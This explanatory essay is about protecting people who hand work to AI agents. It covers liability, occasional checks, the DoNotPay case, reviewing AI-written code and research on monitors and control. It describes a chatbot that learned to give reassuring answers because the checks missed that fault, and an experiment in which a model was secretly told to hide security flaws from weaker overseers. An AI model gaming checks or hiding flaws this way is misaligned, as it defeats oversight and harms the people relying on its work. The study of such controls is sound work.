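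With no protection, a selfish seller provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. That treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average. Prices are whole numbers, so a buyer who wants to end up with more than 1.6 points will pay at most 3. The seller then earns 1 point, which is less than he gets by not trading, so in theory there is no market.

In theory, liability and verifiable service each solve the problem. When service is verifiable, a seller must charge for the treatment he provides. He can set prices of 6 and 10, which earn him 4 points on either treatment, so he has no reason to cheat and buyers should trust him.

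The students behaved differently. Without liability, buyers and sellers traded only about half the time, and efficiency (roughly the share of possible gains achieved) was below 20%. With liability, both figures were above 80%. Verifiable service made no significant difference, because few sellers set the prices that would have removed their temptation to cheat. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before also had little effect. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not raise efficiency, because sellers still often provided too little.

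Liability in this experiment was much stronger than in real life. The software prevented a liable seller from providing too little, whereas a real buyer has to notice the fault, prove it and find a defendant who can pay. The sellers also always knew the right treatment. The experiment therefore shows how well perfectly enforced liability works on sellers who might cheat, but not how the threat of a lawsuit affects honest mistakes.

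### Which protections carry over to an AI agent

A client may be able to sue the company that provides a chatbot or a professional who used it, though not the chatbot itself. This gives both the company and the professional a reason to test the system, make it ask better questions or turn away work the system does badly. A client gets more protection if an insured solicitor adopts the chatbot's draft as his own work, because he is then responsible for it. This protection is weaker for a will, since a fault may surface decades later.

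Verifiable service is easy to achieve with a chatbot, because software can record every search it makes and every document it opens. Such a record can prove that the chatbot opened the Wills Act, but not that it applied the Act correctly. Second opinions now cost very little, though a second chatbot often makes the same mistakes as the first.

A chatbot earns nothing extra by recommending a longer will, so there is less reason to separate deciding what work is needed from doing it. Separation still helps because a system that writes a program and also chooses the tests may choose tests that the program passes, so it is better for someone else to choose them. A client can also pay one solicitor a fixed fee to say what is wrong with a draft, on the understanding that he will not be hired to rewrite it.

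Licensing suits AI systems better than people in one respect, because a test of one copy of a model applies to all identical copies, while every lawyer has to sit the exam. However, the developer may change the model soon after the test, and exam questions usually contain the facts that real clients leave out.

### Deterring bad work with occasional checks

Gary Becker's economic model of crime, from 1968, assumes that an offender compares what he would gain with the penalty he risks. A penalty then deters him if

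chance of detection × penalty > gain

If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain to deter a shortcut. Suppose a company that sells wills can save £30 on each one by skipping a lawyer's review, and an inspector examines one will in 20. To be deterred, the company must expect to lose more than £600 each time it is caught. If it has to give back the £30 it saved, a fine of just over £570 is enough.

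This calculation assumes that the inspector is always right. If she notices only 60% of the skipped reviews she examines, the chance of detection falls to 3% and the penalty must exceed £1,000. If she also wrongly accuses 10% of the inspected companies that did the review, doing the review only reduces the chance of a penalty from 3% to 0.5%, so the penalty must exceed £1,200. If she accused companies equally often whether or not they did the review, no penalty would be large enough to deter them from skipping it.

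Occasional checks therefore reduce the number of expert judgements needed, but some are still needed. Checking 5% of 10,000 wills means 500 reviews by someone who knows the right answer or can establish it. The method also has no effect on mistakes the agent does not know it is making, and it cannot make a company pay more than it has.

A developer can use the same calculation in training, where a penalty is only a lower score and can be as large as they like. But if the checks always miss one kind of fault, the system can still learn to produce it, as the chatbot in the earlier example learned to give reassuring answers about wills.

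### DoNotPay and the missing tests

A regulator can do some of the checking for buyers. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's or hired lawyers to assess it.

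DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC made its order final in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

The FTC asked what evidence DoNotPay had for its advertising. It could do this without deciding whether any particular letter or contract was legally sound, which would have taken an expert in each area of law. A buyer can likewise ask a provider who tested its product, on which documents, and how many failed. DoNotPay allegedly did not know how good its documents were, but the case does not show that they were bad.

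The $193,000 payment was a small deterrent. A company that thought it had a 5% chance of facing such a case would expect to lose $9,650 on average. Bad publicity and the restrictions in the order would add to that loss, but a company with many subscribers could easily gain more from an exaggerated claim.

### A weak monitor that knows the agent's bias

Occasional checks work only if someone knows the right answer in the cases checked. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider a monitor that never knows the right answer but knows the direction of the agent's bias. Their paper is preliminary and theoretical, and they describe its examples as deliberately stylised.

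Suppose an AI system, the actor, decides what share of a dead man's estate to hold back for his debts. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The actor can work out θ exactly, but prefers to hold back θ + b, where b is its bias. The human's loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. A weaker system, the monitor, cannot work out θ but sees b. It may have its own bias, w, which makes it prefer θ + w.

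The human can give the monitor one of three powers:

- **Permissions.** The monitor either lets the actor decide or imposes a default of one half. The default produces an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.
- **Delegation.** The monitor limits the range the actor may choose from. An unbiased monitor facing a bias of 0.3 would set a maximum of 0.7.
- **Rewards.** The monitor changes what the actor gains from each choice. An unbiased monitor deducts 2b points for each unit held back, so the actor chooses the share a that maximises −(a − θ − b)² − 2ba. The best choice is a = θ.

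For example, if the right share is 0.4 and the actor's bias is 0.3, the actor would hold back 0.7 if left alone. With a deduction of 0.6 per unit, it holds back 0.4. This approach is attractive for work that nobody can check because nobody has to know that the right share is 0.4.

A biased monitor uses its power to get what it wants itself. The formulas in the paper give these average losses for the human when the monitor's bias is 0.1:

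| Monitor's power | Actor has no bias | Actor has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Delegation | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With rewards, the monitor always makes the actor hold back 0.1 too much. This greatly improves a badly biased actor but makes an unbiased one worse. If the actor has a bias of 0.3 with some probability and no bias otherwise, permissions are best when that probability is below about 9%, delegation between 9% and 12%, and rewards above 12%.

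### What happens if the monitor misreads the bias

Bergemann and colleagues then prove the stronger result that the human can get exactly the right share every time, which economists call the first best, even if the monitor is biased by an amount she does not know. She only needs to know a limit on the size of the bias.

To achieve this, she gives the monitor a menu of reward schedules for the actor, one for each bias the actor might have. Each schedule cancels the bias it was designed for when the actor reserves a share of the estate between 0 and 1. It also allows two absurd choices, such as reserving 180% or minus 80% of the estate, with rewards that tempt the actor to make one of them only if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. A monitor that wanted slightly too much held back would have to pick a wrong schedule to get it. The actor would then sometimes make an absurd choice, which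 the monitor would dislike far more than the correct reserve. The monitor therefore does best by picking the schedule for the actor's true bias. Absurd choices of this size are enough to make a monitor with a bias of up to about 0.17 pick the right schedule.

The proof assumes that the monitor sees the actor's bias exactly. Suppose an unbiased monitor reads it as 0.2 when it is really 0.3. With the simple deduction, the actor holds back 0.1 too much and the loss is 0.01. With the menu, the actor sets the reserve at 180% whenever the right share is above 0.9, and the average loss is about 0.081. The human would have done almost as well by ignoring both systems and always holding back half. The threat that deters a dishonest monitor also takes effect when an honest monitor makes a mistake, and here it makes the loss about eight times as large.

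Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the monitor might infer the bias from the actor's written reasoning. Current methods probably cannot do this exactly. The lie detectors that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested only had to separate lies from truth, not measure the size of a bias, and they still missed some lies. Someone would also have to check the monitor's accuracy by comparing the actor's choices with right answers, so ground truth is still necessary at an earlier stage. The theory also does not cover the actor's mistakes, because the actor in the model always knows the right answer.

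Only a developer can set rewards in training, so someone using a finished chatbot has to rely on permissions and limits, such as letting it draft an email but not send it.

### When an expert's fee is worth paying

A client can also pay for a check. If she cares only about the average cost, it is worth paying an expert when

fee < probability of a fault × chance that the expert finds it × loss from the fault

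Suppose there is an 8% chance that a draft contains a serious fault, an expert would find and correct the fault 95% of the time, and leaving it uncorrected would cost £50,000. The expert's review is then worth at most 0.08 × 0.95 × £50,000, or £3,800.

She may have no idea whether 8% is right, but she can use the same rule to work out how likely a serious fault must be for a check to be worth its price. If a solicitor quotes £500, she can divide that by 0.95 × £50,000 to get about 1.1%. She then only has to decide whether the chance of a serious fault is higher than that.

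The loss is usually the easiest figure for a lay person to estimate, since she knows roughly what her house is worth and who would go without it. She should add the legal costs if her family would probably end up in a dispute.

She can start from published failure rates to estimate the probability of a fault. In the mystery-shopping study of 2011, experts failed about a quarter of the wills. If only one in ten of those failures would cost £50,000, the probability is 2.5% and the limit is about £1,190, which still justifies a fee of £500. Her own checks should come first because they are free. If she can find 60% of the faults herself, the earlier 8% probability falls to 3.2% and the limit from £3,800 to £1,520.

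The expert's chance of finding a fault depends on what he does for the fee. A solicitor who only reads the draft cannot discover that the client's husband owns half the house, so the client should ask what he will check besides the wording. Even a 95% chance of finding a fault may be optimistic, since about one in five of the wills prepared by solicitors failed in the same study. If he would find only half of serious faults, the £500 fee is worth paying only when the chance of such a fault is above 2%.

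Having a solicitor interview the client can be worth more than having one only read the document. In the invented example of 1,000 documents, 10% had inadequate instructions and the agent made errors in 8% of the rest, so 17.2% would be faulty if nobody checked them. If a solicitor who interviewed the client could correct 95% of both kinds of fault, and each fault would cost £50,000, the interview would be worth paying up to £8,170 for per document.

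The rule treats an 8% chance of losing £50,000 as equal to losing £4,000 for certain. Most people would rather pay the £4,000, especially if they could not recover from the larger loss, so they should treat the limit as a minimum. The rule also doesn't help someone who cannot afford a fee that would be worth paying.

### Standard forms, reversible steps and doing without

A client who cannot afford an expert can use a standard form instead of signing an unchecked draft or giving up. The form suits someone with ordinary circumstances, because a lawyer has already approved its wording. She still has to find out whether hers are ordinary, so a good form starts with questions about property abroad, stepchildren and shared ownership, and directs her elsewhere if she answers yes to any of them.

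A fault does less harm when the step it leads to can be reversed. The woman with the leaking roof can write to her builder and ask for the full £9,000, and if the chatbot was wrong about the law, she has lost very little. But once she accepts £5,000 in full settlement, she probably cannot ask for more, so the time to pay for advice is before she accepts.

A step is reversible in practice only if the person will discover the fault in time. A client can replace her will whenever she likes, but she has no reason to if she doesn't know it is faulty. An unchecked will therefore carries more risk than an unchecked letter, even though she can revoke the will and cannot take back the letter once it is sent.

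Sometimes it is best not to delegate the work at all. Suppose a chatbot-drafted agreement would be worth £3,000 to a client if it worked, but has an 8% chance of causing a £50,000 loss, and a lawyer would charge £5,000 to check it. The expected loss from using it unchecked is £4,000. Both that loss and the lawyer's fee are more than the agreement is worth, so the client is better off without it unless she can find a cheaper check or reduce the possible loss.

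### Code that people no longer review

Software companies make the same decision many times a day. A programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and a colleague traditionally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026.

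The company reached its target only in the tenth month. By then it had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
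| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes roughly tripled and the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Many of the remaining human reviews were silent approvals.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures are coarse because they miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools and encouraged them to experiment, so its productivity gains were probably higher than most companies would get.

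Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show a similar loss of attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. Reviews can also become more superficial while the review rate stays the same. Bodkin and colleagues found that about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use continued to get a human review. But between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code fell by 54% on those pull requests and by 64% on ones with signs of AI.

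Reducing human review is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a review costs £40 in engineer's time, 5% of changes contain a fault, and a reviewer finds half of the faults. By the rule for expert fees, the review is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than £1,600. That justifies reviewing a change to the payment system, where a fault could cost far more, but not a spelling correction on a help page. A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting harmless faults, but a lay client cannot test her solicitor this way.

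### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a check on the people who approve AI-written research instead of on the research itself. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a laboratory trains its models, and questions the team responsible for it. The team gets little notice, so that it cannot study the work just for the audit. It may use AI tools to find and display material during the meeting, but not to produce answers.

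The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Each important question about the design, the code or the process needs an adequate answer from at least one team member. Team members need only be familiar with the results and don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can.

If the team fails, the laboratory must pause every release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the laboratory suspends the team's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. The laboratory does not punish individual researchers, because that would give them a strong reason to bluff.

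The audit is meant to find incapacity, in the sense used for wills, before it causes harm. A team that cannot explain its own experiment could not have found a subtle fault in it. There is some reason to expect such teams. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well than those who learned without it, and were not significantly faster on average.

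If a quarter of a laboratory's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. Deterrence depends on how often a team expects to be audited. Suppose a team saves two weeks by accepting work it does not understand. If the work has a 5% chance of being audited, the delay from failing the audit would have to exceed 40 weeks to outweigh the saving on average. At a 25% chance, the delay would only have to exceed eight weeks. Auditors could reach 25% for the riskiest work by selecting it deliberately.

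Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits in a laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading rules need refining in practice. People can understand a piece of work thoroughly and still miss a fault in it. Few organisations have the expertise to carry out such audits, and those few mostly depend on the laboratories' cooperation.

### Setting a limit on the rate of harm

Audits are too slow for an AI agent that takes thousands of actions a day. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts the agent's freedom after every action. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker systems, the overseers, also rate each action, and the program chooses the action with the highest value of

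usefulness − λ × concern

where concern is the total difference between the overseers' ratings of that action and of the default. The number λ sets how cautious the program is. After a harmful action λ goes up, and after a harmless one it goes down. If the target is harm in 5% of actions, the increase is 19 times as large as the decrease, so λ settles only when about one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate cannot exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

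The method was tested on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and in about half of the cases it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten separate runs of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, and each saw the proposed code and four random files from the project. The default was the solution that took the least work.

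| Policy | Hidden flaw in the chosen code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but the overseers contributed less than this suggests. With the 5% target, the program solved seven more problems than the default and let through 15 hidden flaws, which few companies would accept. A much cruder policy would have done almost as well. Picking the most thorough solution for one problem in 11, chosen at random, and the default for the rest would also have let through flaws 5% of the time and solved about 13.5% of the problems. Better overseers might widen the method's lead over this policy.

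The program also needs feedback after each action on whether that action did harm. In the experiment, the researchers knew this because they had planted the flaws. If a company noticed only 60% of the flaws in its code, the method would keep the rate of noticed flaws at 5%, but the true rate would be about 8.3%. The guarantee also requires a default action that is always harmless. A coding agent might leave the code unchanged, but a harmless default is less obvious for a medical system, because doing nothing can also harm a patient.

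Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls only the average rate of harm. An agent that takes a million actions a year under a limit of 0.1% may still do harm 1,000 times, and one of those times it might delete a hospital's records and their backups. The agent should either need approval for each such action from someone who understands it, or have no permission to take it.
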